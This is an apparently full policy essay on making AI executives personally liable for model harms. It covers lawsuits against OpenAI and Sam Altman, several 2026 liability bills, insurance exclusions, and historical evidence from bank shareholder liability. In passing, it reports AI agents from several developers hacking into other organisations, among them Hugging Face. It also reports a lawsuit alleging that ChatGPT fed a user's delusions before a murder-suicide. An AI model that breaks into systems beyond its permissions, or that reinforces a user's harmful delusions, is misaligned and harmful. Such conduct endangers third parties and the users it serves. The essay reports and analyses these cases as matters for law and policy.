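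In a federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg blames ChatGPT for feeding the delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself. OpenAI and Altman argued that a separate state lawsuit over the same deaths should end the case. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected the argument on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not consider whether Altman had done anything wrong.

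Florida went further than the families in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer-protection law. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. In allegations similar to some of the Raines', the state says that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted longer, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

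Later that month, Florida asked for an order that would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Such an order could affect Altman more than damages would, because an insurer can pay damages for him, but he would have to obey the order himself or risk punishment for contempt. Florida's attorney general had also widened an earlier investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

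Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging mainly that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that Iowa's suit has a separate count about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, and that nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims in parallel. These courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same safety decisions.

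In May 2026 Sam Altman won a prominent case when a jury threw out Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's abandonment of its non-profit origins (Bennett, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case did not concern harm done by a model.

As of early December 2026, no published judgment had ordered an AI executive to pay for harm caused by a model, and no published settlement showed one paying with personal funds.

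### Do insurers still cover AI?

Directors' and officers' policies usually exclude claims for death and physical injury, which companies insure under general liability policies. Those policies normally also cover executives for what they do in their jobs. So if Altman lost the Raine case, the general liability policy would probably matter more to him than the directors' and officers' policy.

Some insurers now exclude AI from both kinds of policy. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers' policies and professional liability policies, which would remove cover for almost any claim arising from the use of AI. These clauses are optional, so an executive's cover depends on the company's policies.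 In California, insurance could not cover punitive damages of the sort the Raines want, whatever the policy said.

Most executives of a large developer would not have to pay personally if they lost their insurance, as long as the developer could indemnify them. The Raines' complaint puts OpenAI's value at $300 billion, and a $10 million judgment is about 0.003% of that. An executive would need the insurance most after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer, and by then her own property would cover very little of the harm. If a model caused $50 billion of damage, an executive who gave up a $1 billion fortune would pay for 2% of it.

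## What personal liability is being proposed for AI executives?

Most of the AI liability proposals of 2025 and 2026 would make companies pay. A few would also punish individuals or make them pay damages, but these differ on how much at fault an executive must be. Several followed a run of disclosures in the summer of 2026. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that their models had hacked into other organisations. OpenAI's models had hacked into the AI hub Hugging Face.

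### Prison for building a forbidden model

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to violate or get round the ban or the pause. A company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it.

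Building or deploying the model would be a crime whether or not anyone was hurt. A chief executive who ordered a forbidden training run could go to prison even if she deleted the model the next day, and so could the engineers who carried out her order.

The summary mentions no required state of mind and no defence. American courts usually presume that a crime with such a heavy penalty requires some guilty knowledge, and an attempt is normally deliberate, so prosecutors would probably have to show that an executive knew what she was building. That could be hard, because the definition is vague. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a model met this definition, and a prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale did.

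In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors justify the bill on the grounds that the companies' leaders admit they do not fully understand their technology, and that the companies have done little to honour their promises to stop if it became unsafe. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which helps explain why they would punish building a model rather than wait for it to cause harm. Damages would not work if the harm they fear is the overthrow of governments, because no court would be left to award them.

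The press release called the bill "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text and that it was unclear how much support they had.

### Executives who ignore warnings

Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, proposed punishing a narrower kind of conduct. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, he argued that executives should face consequences if they knowingly release seriously risky systems, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He did not want to punish every failure, and he left open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

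Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He says his personal legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night, and made him look for dangers that were on nobody's checklist and make sure his staff brought him bad news early. This is one successful founder's account of his own motives. He also goes too far in saying that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable, since the families suing Sam Altman rely on ordinary tort law.

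Tsetis compares AI with supplements, which American food and drug law covers. He was therefore working under the *Park* rule, which allows a manager to be convicted even if he knew nothing of the violation. Most of the conduct he wants to punish in AI executives involves knowing about a danger, so he is asking for a more lenient rule than the one he credits with making him careful.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a similar limit in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers would face strict liability for AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A chief executive who made an honest misjudgement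 after reading good test results would not have to pay for the harm, but her company would.

### Does the Hawley–Murphy bill reach officers?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, points out that nobody at the AI companies told their agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thought only the first of these companies could claim not to have known what its agents might do.

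Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 to close a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that lets hacking by AI agents escape charges. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), their AI Agent Accountability Act would add two kinds of defendant to the law. A developer would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking.

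The developer's test is close to ordinary negligence. Suppose a company's engineers report that an agent can break into other networks, and the company tests it on a computer connected to the internet to save a week. The agent then breaks into a hospital's network. Under present law the company can answer that it never meant this to happen, but that answer would not help under the bill, because the company knew of the ability and left out an obvious safeguard. The operator's test, recklessness, is harder to apply. It normally means being aware of a risk and taking it anyway, so a court would have to decide whether the agent or the person running it must have been aware of the risk.

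Murphy wants the bill to reach individuals. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, reports him as saying that executives as well as companies must face punishment, possibly including prison. But the two tests, as reporters describe them, concern operators and developers and do not mention officers.

Whether an executive could be convicted therefore depends on who counts as a "developer". The hacking law already applies to individuals as well as companies, so if the word covers a person who directs an agent's development, prosecutors could charge her for failing to install safeguards. If it means only the company, they would have to show that she conspired in the company's crime or helped commit it. Both normally require intent, which prosecutors cannot prove now. They might be able to use the *Park* rule instead, but only if courts extended it to the hacking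 law. The bill appears to cover companies, but whether it covers their officers is unsettled.

It is also a little unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, with civil and criminal liability for both groups. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported only that they planned to introduce it.

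### Model bills that may reach managers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures. Both define "developer" so broadly that the term may include the people who run a company as well as the company itself.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. These include 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer would be liable even if it had been careful or the model had acted on its own. It could escape liability only by showing that the model did not cause the harm, or that the developer's own contribution was too remote.

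The bill defines a "frontier AI developer" as a person that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power and develops or controls a frontier model. The definition also covers anyone who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over how it builds, tests or releases its models. It excludes passive investors, lenders and individual board members without such authority.

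A chief executive who decides when to train and release models seems to fit this description. If so, the bill would come closer to the commandite than anything else in the present debate, since managers would have unlimited liability even if they were not at fault, and passive investors would not. Suppose a model does $30 billion of damage and the company can pay $20 billion. The chief executive would owe the victims the other $10 billion, however careful she had been. The victims could also sue her first for the full $30 billion, because developers' liability is joint and several, meaning that each owes the full amount. An unlimited-liability director under the 1867 Act paid only what the company's assets and shareholders could not. However, he could owe money for a decision he had voted against, whereas a part-time director who did not manage the work would not be liable under the model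 bill.

There is a good argument that the drafters meant something else. Lawyers commonly use "controls" or "is controlled by" to cover parent companies and subsidiaries, so that a group cannot avoid liability by putting its AI work in a shell company with no assets. The definition also includes anyone whom a developer controls through managerial authority. Read literally, that could make every engineer on the project liable for a catastrophe, which the drafters can hardly have wanted. But if only companies could be developers, the drafters would not have needed to exempt individual board members. A court could reasonably accept either reading, and a legislature that wanted to include or exclude chief executives would do better to name them.

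The bill's indemnification rule would cancel any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. The institute says the rule is aimed at contracts that shift liability from developers to their business customers. But insurers also promise to indemnify their clients, so read literally, the bill would cancel a developer's liability insurance. It would not stop the company from indemnifying its own chief executive, because both count as developers on the wide reading of that term.

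The second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has the same clause on managerial authority and states that "person" includes individuals. Its definition of a developer is otherwise wider, covering anyone who either carried out a large enough training run or controls a frontier model, while the catastrophe bill requires both. The act would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Victims would have to show that the model was defective, and courts would consider how well the developer had tested it, secured it and kept it under human control. A developer could avoid liability by proving that somebody else had substantially altered the model in a way that caused the harm. If a developer failed to keep its test results and records for six years, the court could infer that they were unfavorable to it.

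A law like this would settle whether ChatGPT is a product and might settle whether Altman counts as its maker, the two difficulties in the Raine family's strict-liability claim. It would not help the Raines, because it would apply only to later harm.

### Liability for the company alone

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026), a former government lawyer in Australia, proposes a new crime that only a company could commit. Slabe borrows from British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set level and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable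 precautions.

Slabe describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof shifted to the company, because the company has the evidence. Nobody would have to show what any particular employee knew, or pretend that the AI had a guilty mind. A convicted company might have to withdraw a model or run a safety programme under court supervision. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability because he thinks convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction and deter useful work.

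Other writers care more about making sure victims are paid. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that a bad enough disaster would bankrupt any developer. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and estimates of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States go as high as $16 trillion. He proposes making the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one could not, in proportion to how risky each was.

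If one developer caused $200 billion of harm and could pay only $80 billion, three rivals with 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining industry's risk would cover the other $120 billion by paying $60 billion, $36 billion and $24 billion. Each developer would therefore have a reason to watch the others. Friedman concedes that developers might take less care if their rivals would share the bill, and suggests that rivals should normally pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. Executives would pay nothing personally.

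Most bills in Congress also concern the company. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in autumn 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who failed to take reasonable care, according to *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) in Reason, which opposes the bill. Unlike the institute's product bill, it would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterward. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a dangerous model shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*).

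Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with children or urge them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

State laws on frontier developers are milder. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws penalize breaches of safety and disclosure rules, and neither gives injured people a new right to sue.

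### Illinois's proposed limit on liability

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

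These thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, but that bill would make developers strictly liable for the largest disasters, while the Illinois proposal would excuse them from paying for disasters caused by mere carelessness. Oddly, families could sue a careless developer for negligence if its model killed 99 people and did little other damage, but not if it killed 100.

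OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Another OpenAI representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for one federal framework. The bill would lapse if Congress passed an overlapping law. Avoiding a patchwork justifies uniform rules, but not rules that excuse carelessness. The better argument for the bill is that it would encourage developers to publish their safety reports, though California already requires the largest ones to publish much of this information without shielding them from lawsuits in return.

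### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Trigger | Fault required | Sanction | Defence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Individuals and companies | Trying to build or deploy banned AI, or to evade the pause | Not stated | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | None stated | Announced September 2026 |
| Tsetis | Executives | Releasing a risky system, neglecting safety staff or hiding problems | Mostly knowledge | Left open | No punishment for honest failure | Article, October 2026 |
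| Aguirre | Executives and board members, besides the company | Harm from highly capable, general and autonomous AI | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct (none for the company) | Damages; criminal penalties in the worst cases | Lesser fault | Essay, 2025 |
| Hawley and Murphy (developers) | Companies; officers uncertain | Hacking by an AI agent | Knew or had reason to know what it could do | Civil and criminal penalties | Reasonable safeguards | Announced October 2026 |
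| Institute's catastrophe bill | Companies; perhaps managers | At least 100 deaths, over $1 billion of damage, or similar | None | Damages and civil penalties | Cause too remote | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Institute's product bill | Companies; perhaps managers | Harm from a defective model | Depends on the type of defect | Damages | Substantial alteration by someone else | Model bill, July 2026 |
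| Slabe | Companies | AI causes harm above a set level | None for prosecutors to prove | Conviction and court orders | Reasonable precautions | Article, August 2026 |
| Friedman | Other frontier companies | Damages exceed what one company can pay | Whatever existing law requires of the first company | A share of the unpaid damages | None for careful rivals, who would pay less | Article, October 2025 |
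| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, with protection from some claims | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of damage, or similar | Intent or recklessness | Damages | Published reports and no recklessness | Before the legislature in April 2026 |

### Why reach past the company?

Tsetis's main reason is that executives can make billions from a risky decision while their company pays for the harm. A company may treat a fine as one more cost, and California's maximum of $1 million is tiny for a developer worth hundreds of billions. But that is also a reason to raise the fine. To justify punishing the executive, Tsetis must show that even a heavy penalty on the company would not change the executive's decision. Such a penalty might fail if the executive expected to leave before the harm was discovered, or if the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

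He also argues that AI differs from a supplement because it affects people who never chose to buy it, through hospitals, schools and power grids. This is a good reason to give strangers a claim, as the scalded passer-by needed one, but it is not enough to show whether that claim should be against the company or the person who runs it.

Slabe would hold only the company liable, partly for practical reasons. A large organisation can cause a disaster through many small failures, none of them serious enough to convict anybody. The offence he proposes would let a court judge the company's safeguards as a whole. He adds that convicting the company also harms the people behind it, since shareholders lose money and officers may lose their careers and reputations. That is true of officers whom the board dismisses, but a founder who controls the board may keep the job while the shareholders bear the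 loss.

Fairness is another reason for caution, because a model's behaviour depends on its users as well as on the engineers and executives who build it. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that lawyers have few precedents for dividing responsibility between developers and users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks nevertheless think existing liability law would work better than new rules. If courts have not yet decided when a developer is responsible for an agent's actions, the developer's chief executive can only guess what she must do to avoid personal liability.

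Some Republican senators worry more about competition. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that at the hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, Joni Ernst said the United States must not fall behind China, and Rick Scott made a similar point. This objection applies to anything that slows developers down, whether the company or the executive is liable. It has more force against a 20-year sentence for building a model than against damages for an executive who hid test results, since honest developers do not need to hide them. Hawley replied that an AI agent is a product, and that the people who make it recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room. OpenAI said it would work with him on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

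A legislature can hold both a company and its officers liable. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws that do this. Under these laws, if negligence causes a worker's death, the employer can be fined tens of millions of dollars and its officers imprisoned for up to 25 years. Slabe's proposed AI offence does not cover officers, but a legislature could add them with a clause like section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, under which managers can be liable for neglect.

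## Does personal liability make managers more careful?

Proposals to make executives personally liable assume that people take more care when their own property or freedom is at risk. Economists have tested this mostly on banks, which left detailed accounts and sometimes competed under different liability rules. In 1998 Carney called the evidence on the effects of limited liability "extremely limited". Researchers have since found good evidence that liability reduces financial risk, but most of their studies concern the liability of bank shareholders, and very few concern physical harm.

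### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

In New England in the 1870s, how much a banker could lose depended partly on when he had married. At common law, most of a wife's money and movable property became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. During the century, the New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but the old rule still applied to couples who had already married. Suppose two bank managers each owned $10,000 and married women with $10,000. The one who married before the law could lose $20,000, while the one who married after it could lose $10,000.

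*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run by these two kinds of manager between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The paper found no evidence that the lighter liability had the benefit of increasing local investment.

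This is the closest test there is of the Victorian reformers' belief, because it concerns the personal fortunes of the people who ran the business. Few men are likely to have chosen a wedding date based on their bank's lending policy. The obvious weakness is that men who married later were usually younger, and young bankers may take more risks under any law. But Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen most, which youth alone would not explain.

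These managers also tended to own shares in their banks, and shareholders in national banks could lose more than they had invested. So the study is about shareholder-directors and people like them. A hired executive with no shares might respond differently.

### The City of Glasgow Bank

The most famous failure of a Victorian bank suggests that unlimited liability does not always keep managers honest. The City of Glasgow Bank had 133 branches, and its 1,819 shareholders, including its directors, all had unlimited liability. In June 1878 it reported healthy profits and declared a dividend. It closed in October, and accountants found that its debts exceeded its assets by £5.2 million.

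*Desperate adventurers and men of straw* (Button, Knott and colleagues, 2015) traces most of the loss to four borrowers, who had received three-quarters of the bank's lending. The bank had recorded the security for these loans at values the borrowers themselves seem to have suggested. The security was actually worth £4.3 million less than they owed.

After the City of Glasgow Bank failed, its liquidators called on shareholders to pay £500 for every £100 of stock they held. When only a third could pay in full, the liquidators called for another £2,250 per £100. Depositors got all their money back, but only 254 shareholders were still solvent at the end (Goodhart and Postel-Vinay, 2024, *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform*). A court sent the bank's manager and one director to prison for 18 months for falsifying the balance sheets, and five other directors for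 eight months for publishing them knowing they were false.

These men had faced the loss of everything they owned, and they lied anyway. One reason is that several of them had much less to lose than their position suggested. Four of the seven owed the bank money, including William Taylor, who owed £73,460. Another, John Innes Wright, had borrowed from the bank to buy the shares a director had to hold. Three had reduced their holdings before the crash. John Stewart sold £5,000 of his £6,000 of stock in January 1878. At the rate the liquidators eventually charged, that sale cut his liability from £165,000 to £27,500, provided the buyers could pay their part.

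The bank had also been in trouble for years, and liability is a poor deterrent for people who are already ruined. Suppose a bank is £100,000 short and a director with £20,000 of property will lose it all if the bank closes today. He can lend to a shipping venture that has one chance in ten of earning the bank £100,000 and nine chances in ten of losing it another £200,000. On average the loan costs the bank £170,000. But it gives him a one-in-ten chance of keeping his property, and if it fails he is no worse off. If the bank had instead had a £100,000 surplus, the same loan would have put his £20,000 at risk, and he would have had good reason to refuse it.

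Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It is a sensible bet for the director in the example, although Goodhart and Postel-Vinay describe it as irrational. They are right that one bank's failure cannot show that liability never works, since the banks where it kept directors careful did not become famous. The failure does show that a rule attached to shares needs some way to stop directors from selling those shares or borrowing from the company it protects.

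### Why Parliament did not single out directors in 1879

The public sympathised with the ordinary shareholders, and the Companies Act 1879 let unlimited banks reduce their members' liability. Joseph McKenna, an MP, proposed that the directors of such banks should keep unlimited liability until a year after they left office. He said directors were the only owners of a bank whom nobody could deceive about its affairs. William Mitchell, a Scottish solicitor, had suggested much the same in a pamphlet, and thought shareholders would pay directors more for accepting the risk.

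In 1867, Sir Stafford Northcote had insisted that Watkin's committee leave the principle of limited liability alone. Now Chancellor of the Exchequer, he rejected McKenna's amendment at once because it would "discourage men who would make desirable Directors". Parliament relied on compulsory outside audits instead.

Goodhart and Postel-Vinay think Northcote had little evidence for this fear. Unlimited banks had found plenty of rich shareholders, since their directors could refuse to register a sale of shares to anyone who looked too poor. Walter Bagehot shared the fear but admitted in 1862 that the great London banks had found excellent directors under unlimited liability. In *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*, Acheson and Turner (2008) examined ownership records and share trading. They found no support for the common beliefs that people of very modest means owned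 the large banks or that shareholders rushed to sell after the Glasgow failure.

This is good evidence about shareholders but weaker evidence about directors. In 1875, 82 of the 134 banks in Britain and Ireland still had unlimited liability, so a man who wanted to direct a bank had fewer ways to avoid it. After 1879 he could have joined the board of almost any rival without accepting unlimited liability. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay allow for this by suggesting extra pay for executives with extra liability. In *The case for tiered liability* (2026), they conclude that Parliament could and should have treated insiders differently from outside shareholders.

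The proposed scheme resembles Lord Romilly's suggestion of double or treble liability, but the liability would be a multiple of what an executive had earned from the bank, not of his shareholding. If the bank failed, a chief executive who had earned £10 million might owe up to £30 million, and other senior people might owe up to twice what they had earned. Selling shares would not reduce the amount owed, but the money would be harder to collect if the executive had already spent his salary.

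### British banks with less liability

The Act of 1879 introduced "reserve liability", under which shareholders promised a fixed extra sum that the bank could call for only if it failed. Unlimited liability almost disappeared within ten years, as Button and colleagues show with figures from research by Acheson, Hickson and Turner.

| British banks with | 1849 | 1869 | 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited liability | 141 | 89 | 2 |
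| Limited liability | 5 | 47 | 45 |
| Reserve liability | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Banks in England and Wales became more cautious, though they should have become more reckless if liability alone determined how much risk they took. Safe assets that a bank could sell quickly rose from just under 30% of the total in 1878 to a little over 40% by the end of the century, while loans to industry shrank.

But too many other factors were involved for the comparison to settle anything. The Glasgow failure had frightened bankers, and the same Act required audits. Shareholders also still had a good deal at stake, since in 1885 they could lose an average of about £3 for every £1 they had invested. Depositors adjusted too. A comparison of 63 English banks in 1874 found that those with limited liability held more capital than those without it, because their depositors had less protection from shareholders' private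 fortunes. A bank with limited liability can therefore be just as safe if its creditors notice the difference and insist on something in return.

Other studies of these banks are about shares and who bought them. Acheson, Hickson and Turner (2010), in *Does Limited Liability Matter?*, found that liability rules made no difference to how easily people could trade bank shares. *The impact of limited liability on ownership and control*, by Acheson and Turner, reports that when one Irish bank converted to limited liability in 1883, its shares spread to people from more places and social backgrounds. Both results weaken the old argument that unlimited liability stops shares from trading, but they concern owners and don't show how carefully managers behaved.

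### Double liability in the United States

From the 1860s to the 1930s, most American bank shareholders had double liability, which Romilly had suggested for British managers. The rule applied to managers only as shareholders, but directors of national banks had to own at least ten $100 shares, so each risked at least $1,000 on top of the investment.

Bank shareholders' double liability was real, but Macey and Miller (1992), in *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders*, found that the officials who wound up failed national banks collected only about half of what they demanded from shareholders.

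American states adopted and dropped double liability at different times, which allows comparisons that British history does not. *Extended liability at early American banks* reports that double liability was associated with more concentrated shareholdings, and that banks in New York and Pennsylvania changed how much they borrowed when their states adopted it. Fewer and larger owners have more reason to watch managers, so concentrated ownership may be one way that owners' liability affects the people who make the loans.

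*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared states with and without double liability for bank shareholders between the 1890s and 1930. Banks whose shareholders had double liability took less risk in normal times, but not during widespread financial distress. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) followed banks through the reforms of the 1930s, when most states abandoned extra liability. Banks in states that kept it borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital, so they could survive larger losses.

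*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression and found that the rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with ordinary limited liability. This is hard to reconcile with Grossman's finding that the benefit of greater liability vanished in bad times, although the period he studied ended in 1930, before the worst of the Depression.

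In *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) compared banks in New York and New Jersey and found no evidence that double liability reduced risk before the Depression. They argue that depositors who felt safe stopped watching the bank, which cancelled out the extra care its shareholders took. Those depositors were, however, slower to withdraw their money when the crisis came.

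Together, these studies make it likely that double liability reduced banks' borrowing and failures, though the size of the effect depended on the period and on what else protected depositors. The states that kept the rule may also have differed in other ways, such as supervising banks more strictly. Because shareholders bore the liability, the results are a better argument for making owners pay than for the commandite, which exempted passive investors. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* concludes that shareholders, rather than deposit insurers, should bear a bank's rare but very large losses.

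### Modern directors with more protection

In 2001 Nevada changed its law so that directors and officers no longer owed damages to their company, its shareholders or its creditors for carelessness, but only for fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law. Donelson and Yust compared Nevada companies with others before and after the change in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (2014), and found that the Nevada companies' value and operating performance fell.

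This tests fault-based liability on managers themselves, so it is unusually relevant. But it measures how well managers served shareholders, who could no longer sue them for carelessness. A company can perform badly without endangering anyone, or be very profitable while being dangerous. The results may also reflect the kind of company Nevada attracted. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely to publish accounts that they later had to correct, and thought that companies wanting lax rules had chosen Nevada to get them. Donelson and Yust's before-and-after comparison partly addresses this problem, but doesn't account for companies that moved to Nevada because of the new law.

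Researchers have also studied directors' and officers' insurance, since a well-insured manager has less to fear from a lawsuit. *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance and Acquisition Outcomes* (Lin, Officer and Zou, 2011) examined Canadian companies, which disclose how much cover they buy. Those with more cover paid higher prices for the companies they took over, and their own share prices did worse when they announced the deals. Insurance may have made their managers careless, or managers who planned risky deals may have bought more of it, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations.

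An insurer could replace some of the lost incentive to be careful by charging reckless companies more or by telling managers to be more careful. Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed people in the industry for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* and found that insurers did very little of this kind of supervision.

In all this research, the directors faced little risk of having to pay personally. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. A small change in that risk may have little effect on how carefully directors act, even if a serious risk would have a large effect.

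### The senior managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish bank executives, who could usually say that somebody else had made the decision. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019.

A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start work. The bank gives the regulator a signed statement of what that person is responsible for, and a map showing how all the responsibilities fit together. Regulators also publish a list of duties, such as preventing financial crime, that the bank must assign to a named person. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in their job could reasonably have taken.

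So the regime holds managers liable only if the regulator proves they were at fault. Parliament had first required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it repealed this rule in May 2016, two months after the regime began for banks. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, with a sentence of up to seven years. Prosecutors brought no case under it in its first nine years.

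Carlos Abarca's case shows how the ordinary rule works. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not reach their money. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking this carefully enough. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined him £81,620. Because managing that supplier was his job, the regulator did not need to show that he had approved the faulty system in bad faith or trace the decision through several committees.

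Such cases are rare. In roughly the first five years the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, opened 34 investigations into senior managers, and one ended in a penalty. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, was fined £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine concerned his own behaviour and had nothing to do with how much risk the bank took.

A rule can change behaviour without many punishments. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed people subject to the regime, and about 95% thought it had a positive effect on individual behaviour. Managers may well know their responsibilities better when they have signed a list of them. But the respondents were assessing a regime run by their own regulator, and no group of similar British banks stayed outside it for comparison. Banks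 also had to hold much more capital after 2008, so even if they took fewer risks, the regime might not be the cause.

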